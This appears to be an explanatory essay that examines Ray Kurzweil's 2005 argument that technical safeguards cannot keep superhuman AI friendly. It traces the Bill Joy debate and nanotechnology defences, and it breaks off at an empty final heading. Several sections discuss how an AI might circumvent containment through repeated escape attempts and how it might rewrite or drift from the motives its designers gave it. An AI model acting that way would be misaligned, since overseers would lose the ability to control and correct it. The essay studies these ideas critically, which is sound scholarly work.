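# Ray Kurzweil's 2005 claim that no purely technical strategy can make strong AI friendly

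## The forecast and the dispute behind the claim

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who works on pattern recognition, or getting computers to recognize printed letters or speech. He built the first reading machine for the blind. Since the 1980s he has also written books of technological forecasts. The best known, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence within a few decades and that people will merge with it. Towards the end of chapter 8, he asks how anyone could keep such machines friendly to human beings. He answers that no purely technical strategy will work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around what a lesser one has devised. He puts his hopes in the values of the society that builds the machines.

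That is an odd conclusion for an engineer. Kurzweil reached it during a public argument over whether some technologies are too dangerous to develop at all. He had started that argument himself five years earlier, more or less by accident.

### What Kurzweil forecast

Kurzweil began forecasting because he thought most inventions fail by arriving at the wrong time, before the parts and markets they need exist. He modeled how fast electronics, memory and communications improve, and found exponential growth nearly everywhere. Under what he named the law of accelerating returns, each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century produced about twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the twenty-first will produce about twenty thousand. It is far from obvious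 that progress has a rate, but his claim about friendliness needs only the much weaker premise that machines end up more intelligent than people.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted that a period of consolidation would follow, with rapid gains in machine intelligence, before the Singularity in 2045. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics and uses it for a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

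The gap between the two dates comes from arithmetic about hardware. Kurzweil takes 10^16 calculations per second as enough to reproduce one human brain. Rounding humanity up to ten billion brains gives a total of 10^26. In *The Singularity*, an interview with the website Edge, he expected machines to pass that total around 2030. He does not count merely matching humanity as a Singularity. By the mid-2040s, though, a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second. If the world spent about 10^12 dollars a year on computing, it would buy a billion such machines annually, with a combined 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all the human brains of 2005. Kurzweil grants that hardware is not enough. For the software, he counted on reverse engineering the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out how each region computes, and rebuilding those methods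 in faster materials.

Kurzweil calls the resulting machines strong AI, which he defines by ability alone, as AI at the human level and beyond. Philosophers use the phrase in another sense. John Searle of Berkeley used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind, which he spent much of his career attacking.

Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain and work alongside its neurons, until nobody could draw a line between person and machine. He counts all intelligence that descends from human civilisation as human, so when he writes that "we" will become vastly more intelligent, most of that "we" is not biological. He told Edge that the machines would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who would rather stay as they are, very friendly and attentive to their every need. In the 2005 book, however, he treats that friendliness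 as an open question.

### Bill Joy's alarm

In September 1998 Kurzweil and Searle debated machine consciousness at a technology conference at Lake Tahoe. They continued in the hotel bar, where Searle was sitting with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He hoped to bring Joy up to speed on the debate, but after reading the manuscript Joy was worried about something other than consciousness.

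In *Why the future doesn't need us*, his essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) discusses the passage that troubled him most. It describes how people might lose control of machines without anyone seizing it. Machines make better decisions than people, so people hand over more and more decisions, until the systems that keep society running are too complex for any human to manage. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil's reader learns only on turning the page that Kurzweil is quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Joy thought Kaczynski murderous and criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

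Joy found a similar scenario in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human beings in a completely free market to the marsupials of South America after the northern mammals crossed the isthmus of Panama. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive prices beyond what humans could afford. Moravec allowed that taxes and other government coercion could delay this, perhaps for a long while. Worried, Joy asked a friend, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, about Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which did not much comfort Joy.

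The essay popularised the initials GNR, which Kurzweil also uses, for genetics (the redesign of living things), nanotechnology (the building of devices molecule by molecule) and robotics (intelligent machines). In Kurzweil's chapter the R means strong AI. Joy argued that these technologies differ from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century in who can use them. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely held secrets, and the older weapons programmes mostly needed large facilities run by governments. GNR might need only knowledge, and companies were developing it for profit. The worst danger, in his view, was that its products can copy themselves, so one device can become a great many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

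Joy roughly accepted Kurzweil's timetable and thought computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot might exist by 2030. He disagreed about the odds and about how to respond. He quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which he did not find encouraging. He also distrusted defences. A protective swarm of nanobots could malfunction and attack the living world, and he expected shields against the other two technologies to arrive too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. He therefore favoured what he called relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology. In his version, people would limit work on the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

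As a precedent, Joy had the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted inspection on that model but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, and he admitted that companies and private citizens would resist the intrusion. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

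The essay drew wide attention. Karin (2000), writing that July as director of NPACI, an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had since repeated his concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. Kurzweil later cited a *New York Times* estimate that about ten thousand articles had been written about the essay. Organisers began inviting the two men to debate, with Kurzweil cast as the optimist, but he spent most of his time on stage defending Joy's view that the dangers were technically feasible. Kurzweil had taken these dangers seriously for years. While writing his first book in the mid-1980s, he had left out engineered diseases for fear of giving somebody the idea.

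By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their famous quarrel suggests. Joy had become a venture capitalist whose investments included nanotechnology, and he wrote to Kurzweil that he had never meant a general prohibition. He wanted, for instance, to ban self-replicating nanotechnology and to have scientists stop putting the gene sequences of dangerous pathogens on the internet. Kurzweil agreed about the sequences and accepted the ban with two exceptions. He calls such restrictions "fine-grained relinquishment".

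Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who was among the first to warn the public about global warming, went much further. He argued in his book *Enough* that humanity already has sufficient technology and should stop there. He compared technology to beer, saying that one is good and two may be better, but eight are a mistake. His position amounted to broad relinquishment, which means giving up whole fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected this as unworkable and dangerous. The disagreement had already appeared in the Edge interview, where Kurzweil granted that Joy was right about the dangers but insisted that "you can't stop ongoing development".

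### The order of chapter 8

In chapter 8, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR", Kurzweil considers how humanity could survive technological development if it cannot be stopped. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of risks by how many people they affect and how badly they harm them. Existential risks rank highest on both scales because they threaten the survival of humanity as a whole. Genocide and nuclear terrorism are as severe for their victims but affect fewer people. Kurzweil agrees with Bostrom that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error. He considers several candidates, including asteroids, particle accelerator accidents and the possibility that our world is a simulation someone might switch off, and ranks them all well below GNR.

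Kurzweil discusses genetics first because its danger had already arrived. He writes that a routine college laboratory could produce a pathogen worse than nuclear weapons. He proposed specific defences: quicker approval of new medicines, random blood testing around the world for unknown pathogens, and heavy spending on general antiviral drugs, particularly those based on RNA interference, which blocks the expression of chosen genes. He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. Two cases encouraged him. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers sequenced the virus within thirty-one days, whereas sequencing HIV had taken fifteen years. In the 1970s, biologists paused gene splicing for ten months while they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference, and Kurzweil knew of no reported accident in the thirty years since.

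The nanotechnology devices Kurzweil wanted to defend against did not exist, so he had to calculate the threat. The classic fear is gray goo, tiny robots that keep copying themselves out of living matter. Kurzweil estimates that life on Earth contains 10^45 carbon atoms and that one robot would need 10^6. Consuming everything would therefore take 10^39 robots, which a single robot could produce in about 130 doublings, or around three and a half hours at a hundred seconds per doubling. Real robots would be slower because they would have to travel, and Kurzweil allows weeks for that. He then points out that an attacker could get around the delay by spreading the robots thinly and quietly during those weeks and then setting them to multiply everywhere at once, in a final phase lasting about ninety minutes.

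He offers two main protections against this. One is the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which devices don't store the instructions for copying themselves and must fetch them from a secure central server. The other is an immune system of defensive nanobots already in place throughout the environment. Kurzweil acknowledges that neither is perfect. A determined attacker could redesign a device to store its instructions, much as people had stripped the copy protection from music files, and a hacker could turn the immune system against the world it protects. He concludes that each barrier works up to a certain level of sophistication and that defenders must try to stay at least a step ahead.

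Strong AI comes last and gets much less space, with one paragraph in the middle of the chapter and a short later passage headed "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI". In that passage Kurzweil discusses the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to stay benevolent towards humanity even as it rewrites itself, which matters if a machine can improve its own design in ever faster cycles. Kurzweil thought such proposals were useful for discussion but no guarantee. In the last of the nine points in the chapter's closing programme, he says the measures in the first eight will be inadequate against strong AI that goes wrong.

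The placing follows from the order in which Kurzweil expected the dangers to arise. He expected nanobots in the body to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s. Hostile nanobots would then become the greater risk, until strong AI was available to deal with them. Each new technology would counter the previous danger but be more dangerous itself. Strong AI is the last in the series, and he names no later technology that could counter it.

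Kurzweil ends the chapter with an imaginary conversation. Molly, a woman from 2004, asks him about strong AI, and he says the good news is that it will be smart enough to help people keep ahead of malevolent nanotechnology. "Assuming it's on our side," says Ned Ludd, the machine-breaker of English legend. "Indeed," Kurzweil replies. He has a server and an immune system to set against nanobots, and antiviral drugs against a plague, but it is unclear what would protect people from a danger that is itself intelligent.

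## Why Kurzweil thought technical safeguards would fail

Kurzweil writes about controlling strong AI in four places, one in chapter 5 and three in chapter 8. He never gives the full argument, and he makes stronger claims in some places than in others, so the exact wording matters.

In chapter 5 Kurzweil compares strong AI with nanotechnology. He thinks it doesn't matter whether an AI starts with a robot body, because a sufficiently intelligent machine will find some way to affect the world and can build itself a body if it needs one. He says people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, because it is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, whereas "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". He doesn't explain there why this is innate.

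In the paragraph on strong AI midway through chapter 8, Kurzweil repeats that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and infers that the methods for controlling nanotechnology won't work on it. He is more careful about Friendly AI, writing that "it is infeasible today to devise strategies that will absolutely ensure" human ethics and values in future machines.

Kurzweil argues in his passage on unfriendly AI (p. 420) that the barriers that hold nanobots work only because nanobots lack intelligence, while intelligent entities "have the cleverness to easily overcome such barriers". He then describes Yudkowsky's proposals and concludes that "there will be no absolute protection against strong AI".

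Kurzweil makes the claim most boldly on page 424, in the last item of the chapter's defence programme, where he writes that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". His reason is that a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser one produced.

### How the broadcast architecture works

The safeguard Kurzweil has in mind on page 420 is the broadcast architecture, in which nanobots fetch their copying instructions from a central server. He cites Merkle's *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (1995) for the idea, but he thought it useless against strong AI.

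The older design for a self-copying machine comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer runs a program that directs a constructor to build copies of the computer, the program and the constructor itself. Each copy has everything it needs to make more copies. Living things also carry their own plans. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that engineers don't have to build machines this way. They can take the computer out of the device and leave only the constructor.

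In the resulting system, one central computer stores and decodes the plans and sends out a stream of very simple instructions, for example as changes in pressure. Each robot carries out the instructions as they arrive and keeps no plan of what it is building. Kurzweil mentions estimates of up to 10^18 robots, all receiving the same instruction at once. He says each robot also has a little memory that blocks some instructions and fills in local details, so that different robots can make different parts.

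If copying gets out of control, the operator turns off the central source of instructions, and the constructors stop because none of them stores the next instruction. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins and stop without those messages. In one experiment they cite, blocking the messages for a single protein cut its production by 98 per cent. Freitas and Merkle call the architecture "inherently safe" because the constructors cannot act on their own, which is clearest when the central computer is a large machine under direct human control.

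Kurzweil is less confident, and he explains how someone could defeat each of several refinements. Designers could have each device destroy its codes after use, but someone could modify it to pass them on to the next generation. If designers gave it too little memory for the full code, someone could add more. If they encrypted the codes and made them expire, someone could remove that protection, as with the music files. He concludes that the architecture should prevent accidents but may not stop a determined enemy.

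In all of these cases the enemy is a person, and the nanobot itself never works out that it needs more memory. A strong AI might work that out, which would make it both the device and the determined enemy.

Kurzweil doesn't spell out a further difficulty with applying the broadcast architecture to strong AI. The architecture makes a constructor safe by removing its ability to compute, which leaves what Freitas and Merkle describe as essentially a remote-controlled machine. A strong AI without that ability would no longer be a strong AI. An engineer could put the intelligence in the central computer instead, but then the AI that people were worried about would control 10^18 constructors. Kurzweil is surely right that this safeguard doesn't carry over to strong AI, but it is much less obvious that every other technical safeguard fails too.

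### The argument in steps

Put together from the four passages, Kurzweil's reasoning looks something like this:

1. Strong AI will become more intelligent than the people who try to make it safe.
2. Any technical safeguard is a measure that those people, the lesser intelligence, produce.
3. A greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures that a lesser intelligence produced.
4. A safeguard that the AI will circumvent is not workable.
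5. Therefore no purely technical strategy for making strong AI safe is workable.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Kurzweil argues that machines will outgrow people because they can directly share what they learn, pool their computing power, remember things exactly and combine the best human skills from every field. He thinks that once they match human intelligence, they will quickly surpass it.

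He does not think this will happen overnight, however. Kurzweil accepts the logic of what he calls runaway AI, but disputes the usual claim that machines will start redesigning themselves as soon as they reach the human level. He imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Even with the design of the brain in front of them, they would not get far, and they would probably struggle to build a simple computer. A machine that has just passed the Turing test is about as capable as they are. A hundred engineers would do better, and a machine equal to a million fast engineers would do much better, but reaching that level takes time. So by his own account there will be a period after 2029 when people are dealing with machines no cleverer than themselves. His argument gives no reason why safeguards should fail during that period, and implies only that the machines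 will eventually outgrow them.

People also may not have to design every safeguard themselves. If strong AI can help defend against nanotechnology, as Kurzweil expects, it could presumably help design defences against other strong AI too, and those safeguards would come from an equal intelligence. But somebody would first have to make sure that the helping AI really was helpful, which is Ned Ludd's worry at the end of the chapter. If people do the checking, all the later safeguards still depend on a human one.

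The argument depends mostly on the word "always" in the third premise. On page 420 Kurzweil says that intelligent entities can overcome such barriers "by definition". This can't be right as it stands, because if intelligence meant the ability to get past any barrier, a machine could beat every human expert at every subject and its intelligence would still be in doubt until it had escaped from something. Elsewhere he uses the word in a sense closer to ability at reasoning, science and engineering, and whether that ability gets a machine past a given barrier depends on the barrier.

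Kurzweil could make a better argument from his point that a barrier against nanobots works only up to a certain level of sophistication. Human defenders can keep up with human attackers because the two sides are about equally clever. They would fall behind a machine whose abilities keep growing, and any fixed barrier would eventually be too simple to stop it. This is plausible, but it assumes that more intelligence always helps an attacker get past a barrier. Some barriers may depend on physical limits or mathematics that cleverness doesn't change.

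### From no guarantee to no workable strategy

Kurzweil's conclusion also becomes stronger between the middle of the chapter and the end. At first he says that no strategy available today will "absolutely ensure" good values. He then says there is "no absolute protection". By page 424 he says that no purely technical strategy is even "workable", and he has dropped the word "today".

A safeguard with a one per cent chance of failure offers no absolute protection, but many people would call it workable, depending on what happens when it fails. Kurzweil usually agrees. He insists that the flaws in the nanotechnology defences don't "mean that protection is impossible". He defends the nanobot immune system, despite its risks, on the ground that people also risk autoimmune disease but would be worse off with no immune system at all.

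Kurzweil might reply that strong AI deserves a stricter standard. He says humanity needs "the highest possible level of confidence" in its defences against existential risks. That is reasonable, but it is not a demand for certainty, and he would have to hold his own proposal to the same standard.

Kurzweil's step from "imperfect" to "unworkable" looks more reasonable if a machine can keep trying to escape. Suppose a barrier stops 99 per cent of attempts to get past it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops all of *n* attempts is 0.99^*n*, which is about 37 per cent for a hundred attempts and under 1 per cent for five hundred. A fast machine that kept trying would soon get out. Kurzweil doesn't make this calculation, and it is only an illustration, because real attempts would not be independent when both sides learn from failures.

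However, the word "purely" limits the claim. Strictly, Kurzweil rules out only relying on technical measures alone, and they might still be useful alongside something else. He seems to think so, since in the same defence programme he recommends supporting work on the technologies needed to guide strong AI safely, and increasing that support substantially as strong AI gets closer.

### Barriers and motives

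The calculation above assumes that the machine keeps trying to get out. Whether it does depends on its goals. A "technical strategy" can mean either containment or motivational design. Containment is any barrier meant to stop an AI from doing what it would otherwise choose to do, such as the broadcast architecture, a locked room or an off switch. Motivational design means building an AI that does not want to do harm.

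Kurzweil's stated reason fits containment well, since "circumvent" implies an obstacle. But a machine needs some motive to get around an obstacle, and a machine that wants people to flourish has no obvious reason to circumvent its own concern for them, however intelligent it becomes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected on roughly these grounds in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005).

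Kurzweil knew about motivational design. On page 420 he goes straight from the broadcast architecture to Yudkowsky's proposal for "paradigms, architectures, and ethical rules" that would keep a self-improving machine friendly. But he doesn't argue that a machine would get around these. Instead he reports Yudkowsky's own standard, which is that designers must "get it right the first time" and make no mistake that can't be corrected, because nobody can recall a self-improving strong AI. In the next sentence Kurzweil denies that absolute protection is possible. His case against motivational design therefore seems to be that the designers are bound to make a mistake somewhere. That may well be true, but the argument would apply even if the machine were no cleverer than its designers.

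Kurzweil could repair the argument by bringing in self-modification. In his description of runaway AI, the machines repeatedly read, understand and improve their own design. That design must include their motives, so they could inspect and revise the motives people gave them, like anything else designed by a lesser intelligence. On this reading, motivational design is no safer than a barrier, because the machines could rewrite their motives as easily as they could get past the barrier.

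A machine that redesigns itself could lose its original motives in two ways. It might revise them on purpose, after deciding that its designers had been confused or had worded something badly. Or it might lose them by accident, through small errors that build up over thousands of redesigns. Deliberate revision is harder to explain, because the machine has to judge the change by the motives it already has, and Yudkowsky argues that a mind would normally want to preserve its own goals. Accidental drift avoids this objection because it can happen even to a machine that wants to keep its goals. Drift is probably the stronger version of Kurzweil's argument, although it depends on careless copying, and a more intelligent machine might be more careful.

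One example in the book both supports and weakens Kurzweil's argument. He says that he overcame an inherited disposition to diabetes through diet, exercise and heavy use of supplements, so he found a way around a tendency that evolution, which has no intelligence, had given him. But he did so because he wanted to stay alive and healthy, and evolution presumably had something to do with that desire too. A few lines later he says that an adult who changed his genes would still have a character shaped mainly by the original ones, because they had already influenced all his experience up to then. He evidently thought that some parts of an original design could survive a thorough rewrite.

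### Kurzweil's remedy under his own premise

If a greater intelligence always gets around or rewrites what a lesser one gave it, Kurzweil's alternative to a technical strategy is also in doubt. He proposes fostering "liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity" in society, so that the machines developed within it will reflect those values. But the values would still come from humans, the lesser intelligence, and it is unclear why the machines would keep them.

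Kurzweil seems inconsistent about whether values from a lesser intelligence can last in a greater one. If they can, engineers could try to instil good values deliberately, and he has given no reason why this must fail. If they can't, the values of a free society will be lost just as the engineers' rules would be, only less directly.

One answer is that people will merge with the machines. Kurzweil writes that strong AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and a merger would leave no separate greater intelligence to control. But the merged mind would still have to keep those values as it changed. Kurzweil expects its nonbiological part to become predominant and a postbiological era to follow eventually. He suggests in one of the book's dialogues that something could survive such changes. Molly's future self in 2104 can change her body and much of her personality in an instant,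 but says that "my true core changes only gradually". If her core can survive a century of self-modification, a designer may hope for the same in a machine.

Kurzweil might also say that machines will inherit human values along with human ways of thinking, since he expected engineers to build strong AI by reverse engineering the brain. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006), J. Storrs Hall wrote that Kurzweil "finesses the issue of runaway AI" by modelling the machines on human brains, with human morals built in. Hall thought this approach prudent but doubted that anyone would wait for it. He expected programs that learn for themselves one or two decades earlier than Kurzweil did. He also thought that companies, which already used decision software that none of their managers understood, would soon have systems that made better decisions than the managers.

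If Hall has read him correctly, Kurzweil's remedy includes a technical strategy after all. Copying the brain because brains come with human values is a way of building the machine to have good motives. That is motivational design, even if most of the design comes from evolution. Brains also come with cruelty and ambition, so somebody would still have to decide what to copy.

Kurzweil acknowledges that his remedy might fail. He calls his argument for the open market "subtle" and presents it as his belief. He writes of the plan to foster good values, "If this sounds vague, it is." He only hopes that "our values will remain influential" in the postbiological era, and he calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof" but "the primary means we have today" of influencing strong AI. In the chapter's closing paragraph, he also mentions "an apparent lack of consensus on what those values should be".

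These admissions are to his credit, but they weaken his case against Friendly AI. He objects to the technical approach because it can't guarantee success, then recommends an alternative that can't guarantee it either. He may still be right to prefer that alternative. Values that reach the machines through millions of people and products might last better than values that one team of engineers writes down, for instance because no single mistake would spoil all of them. But the gap between greater and lesser intelligence doesn't support his preference, because it is the same in both cases.

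## What Kurzweil proposed instead

Kurzweil therefore needs another reason to trust society more than engineers. The best one in chapter 8 is that he expects strong AI to emerge in small steps from many separate projects, with people buying and using each version before anyone builds the next. If he is right, people will have many chances to influence what the machines become, and no single team will have to decide this in advance.

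His proposals all depend on this picture to some degree. He wants society to foster good values, and he wants an open market to test each new product. He expects people to merge with the machines, and he thinks technology is safer when it is widely distributed and developed in the open. He also argues at length that stopping development would make things worse.

### Values and the market

Kurzweil wants people to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity now because he thinks AI will take on the values of the society around it, whether or not anyone plans for this. Values influence what engineers work on, what companies sell and what customers buy. On this view, a tolerant society will end up with different machines from an intolerant one, even if their engineers have the same technical training. Much of the work of making AI safe would then be ordinary politics and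 education, which people could start decades before the machines exist.

Kurzweil expects those values to get into the machines through the market. He wants progress to be incremental, with each step "subject to market acceptance", meaning that people choose to buy and use the result. If a company sold a household robot that bullied children, customers would return it, and the company would have to fix it or lose business to a rival. Customers wouldn't need a theory of friendliness or an understanding of how the robot works, because they would only have to know what they won't tolerate. Because millions of people with different interests are choosing, Kurzweil expects the technology to embody widespread human values, which may differ from those of its designers.

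That is an advantage over writing the values down beforehand, provided that customers notice what is wrong in time. Another remark in the chapter suggests they might not. Kurzweil argues that nobody can stop GNR because it will come from "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself". If so, the market could approve every step and people could still end up with something they would never have chosen. He also says that competition makes it "an economic imperative" to keep going and that giving up would be economic suicide. But if a company must adopt a product or go bankrupt, its decision to adopt it shows very little about its values.

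### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's most ambitious proposal is that people merge with AI. He expects AI to be inside people's bodies and brains, and so to share their values. In its strongest form, the idea is that people won't need to control a greater intelligence if it is their own. A child doesn't need a plan for restraining the much cleverer adult she will become, because the adult develops gradually from the child and keeps many of her attachments. Kurzweil expects something similar as the nonbiological part of a person's thinking grows.

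However, he describes how the same technology could be turned against its users. He asks who is controlling the nanobots and whom they are communicating with. He imagines a government, an extremist group or one clever individual putting trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply. These could then monitor people's thoughts and even control them. Hackers could also take over nanobots already in people's bodies. Kurzweil considers these dangers serious but not existential, and he expects people to devise countermeasures. Still, software inside the brain gives an attacker a more direct way to control someone than software outside it. The merger protects people only if they keep control of the part they have added, which looks like the original problem on a smaller scale.

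### Distribution and openness

Kurzweil saw technology moving from centralised to distributed forms and thought this would make the world more stable. A city, a nuclear power station or an oil pipeline concentrates people or energy, so one accident or attack can do enormous damage. If a hub of the internet fails, information takes another route, and Kurzweil noted that nothing had substantially disrupted the network. He wanted energy to be distributed too, with microscopic fuel cells and cheap solar panels powering everything from phones to cars. He also expected people to leave the big cities and meet in virtual reality.

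His examples come from energy, transport and communications, but the argument also applies to AI. If many makers built AIs, one that went wrong would be a local failure, and the others could help to deal with it. A mistake in a single central AI would affect everyone at once. But a network also gives a hostile program somewhere to spread. Unlike a broken hub, which just stops working, a virus copies itself to the next machine. In Kurzweil's own gray goo calculation, the attacker succeeds by distributing the nanobots first.

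Kurzweil favoured openness because he thought secrecy would fail. Secret government programmes would exist alongside underground work that nobody could prevent, and he expected dangerous applications to prevail in such an unstable environment. But he agreed with Joy that researchers should not publish the gene sequences of pathogens. He also approved of guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation founded by Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson. These would restrict the means of developing molecular manufacturing to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the rules. He accepted that the open market he proposed would involve oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, though he worried about privacy.

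### The computer-virus precedent

Kurzweil's main evidence that an open system can defend itself is the computer virus. He chose it because it was a non-biological self-replicator that hadn't existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they lived in. Instead, without an overall design, programmers built what Kurzweil calls an immune system. They responded to each new virus and wrote heuristic algorithms, or rules of thumb, to catch later ones early. Viruses still did damage in 2005, but Kurzweil judged it a small fraction of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

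He thought openness explained this success. The software industry had no regulation and hardly any certification, and responsible programmers could easily get the knowledge they needed to fight viruses. He argued that if governments had restricted that knowledge, responses would have been far slower and the attackers would probably have gained an advantage. He contrasted this with biotechnology, where scientists developing defences must follow regulations at every step while bioterrorists ignore them.

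One objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil replies that some of them could, because software runs emergency call centres, intensive-care monitors and aircraft. He then claims that the harmlessness of the rest supports his case, because more people are willing to write a virus that won't kill anyone, and everyone else puts less effort into stopping it. He expects fewer people to create deadly replicators and the defence against them to be much more serious.

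This is ingenious, but it leaves out what happens when the defence fails. Programmers built the immune system by trial and error, writing fixes after viruses had got through and done damage. Kurzweil himself says humanity can't deal with existential risks that way. The viruses of 2005 also had human authors and no intelligence of their own, so the defenders faced people about as clever as themselves. Like the broadcast architecture, the precedent applies only to devices that can't think for themselves. Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, preferred comparisons with nuclear weapons and influenza.

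Kurzweil says the battle against software viruses will never end, and that the stakes will be "immeasurably greater" once software runs in people's brains and controls the nanobot immune system.

### The case against stopping

Kurzweil thought that giving up whole fields of technology would prolong a great deal of suffering. He claimed that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million deaths in the United States alone. He also blamed Greenpeace and other campaigners for delaying Golden Rice by at least five years. Scientists had genetically modified this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and lack of that vitamin was blinding half a million children a year. Kurzweil thought regulators and campaigners considered the harm a new technology might do but gave very little weight to the harm of going without it.

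For the same reason, Kurzweil disliked the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an action if some scientists see even a small risk of disaster in it. He preferred the "proactionary principle" of the transhumanist writer Max More, under which people should weigh the risks of acting against those of doing nothing.

He also argued that broad relinquishment would take a tyranny to enforce. Engineers in electronics, medicine and energy, for instance, were all making their devices smaller, by a factor of about four in each dimension per decade, and would all eventually reach nanotechnology. A government that wanted to prevent it would have to stop miniaturisation everywhere. Kurzweil supported this argument with a passage describing modern technology as a unified system, in which nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good ones, then revealed that Kaczynski was, once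 again, the author. Kurzweil agreed with him that the benefits and dangers are entangled but disagreed about which are greater.

Only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and Kurzweil thought such a state was unlikely because cheap communication undermines totalitarian governments. He credited fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with defeating the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev.

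Even a totalitarian ban would leave some people working underground, and Kurzweil expected them to be the least responsible ones, such as rogue states. Responsible researchers who would otherwise be developing defences would lose access to the tools. This argument is strong for viruses and nanobots but much weaker for strong AI, because it assumes that researchers with the right tools could build defences that work, and Kurzweil says that a greater intelligence will get around any technical measure. If so, a ban on strong AI wouldn't deprive the defenders of much. To keep the argument, he would have to admit that some technical defences against strong AI are worth having.

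Kurzweil did accept narrower restrictions. He regarded safety regulation as a form of fine-grained relinquishment and thought regulation would always have a place. He also accepted a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology, except for a nanobot immune system, which he thought would eventually have to copy itself to keep up with attackers, and probes to explore other planetary systems.

He also accepted temporary pauses, at least when they led to rules. He praised the ten-month halt in gene splicing that ended with the Asilomar guidelines. He was less happy with a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people, which transplant surgeons had adopted for fear of spreading new viruses, because it might delay organs for the millions who die each year of heart, kidney and liver disease. He mentioned a proposal to replace the moratorium with guidelines and regulations.

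### Restatements from 2014 to 2023

In December 2014, TIME published Kurzweil's essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. The summary on TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* page presents it as a reply to "two great thinkers" who saw danger in AI, and as an explanation of how to make AI safe. Kurzweil had promised nothing so definite about strong AI in Chapter 8.

In 2017 Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, spoke to a gathering of future policymakers in a conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said that AI was "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars". He added that people had always made tools to extend their reach, and that their phones already extended their brains. He expected such devices to go inside the body eventually but called the difference between inside and outside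 arbitrary.

Kurzweil wanted people to guide AI rather than ban it or slow it down. His model was still the Asilomar conference on biotechnology. He said that abuse of biotechnology, whether accidental or deliberate, had so far harmed nobody. He must have meant "abuse" narrowly, since he complains in chapter 8 about how severely regulators react when a patient dies in a gene-therapy trial. AI researchers had just held their own conference at Asilomar, which Kurzweil attended, to draw up principles for AI.

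The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *Wired*, asked for specifics, suggesting that Congress might require developers to share their data or that the government might fund its own AI laboratory. Kurzweil favoured open-source data and algorithms, and cited TensorFlow, the AI software that Google had released to the public. But he said it wasn't clear what the right answers were, and that he expected humanity to make it through but not without "difficult episodes".

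In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter on AI. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, explained why he hadn't signed. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also saw a coordination problem, because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that refused. He didn't want to hold up research in medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed people could address the signers' concerns "in a more tailored way".

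The proposed pause was fairly modest by the standards of chapter 8. It was temporary, it left most AI research alone, and its minimum length was shorter than the gene-splicing halt that Kurzweil had praised. His point about coordination may explain why he treated the two differently. The biologists of the 1970s were mostly academic colleagues, while the AI laboratories were commercial rivals, and Kurzweil's own employer was one of them. This is a reasonable objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to a pause that governments enforce on everybody. He doesn't say what the more tailored measures would be, so it is hard to tell which restrictions he would have supported.

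### Alignment research and the 2005 claim

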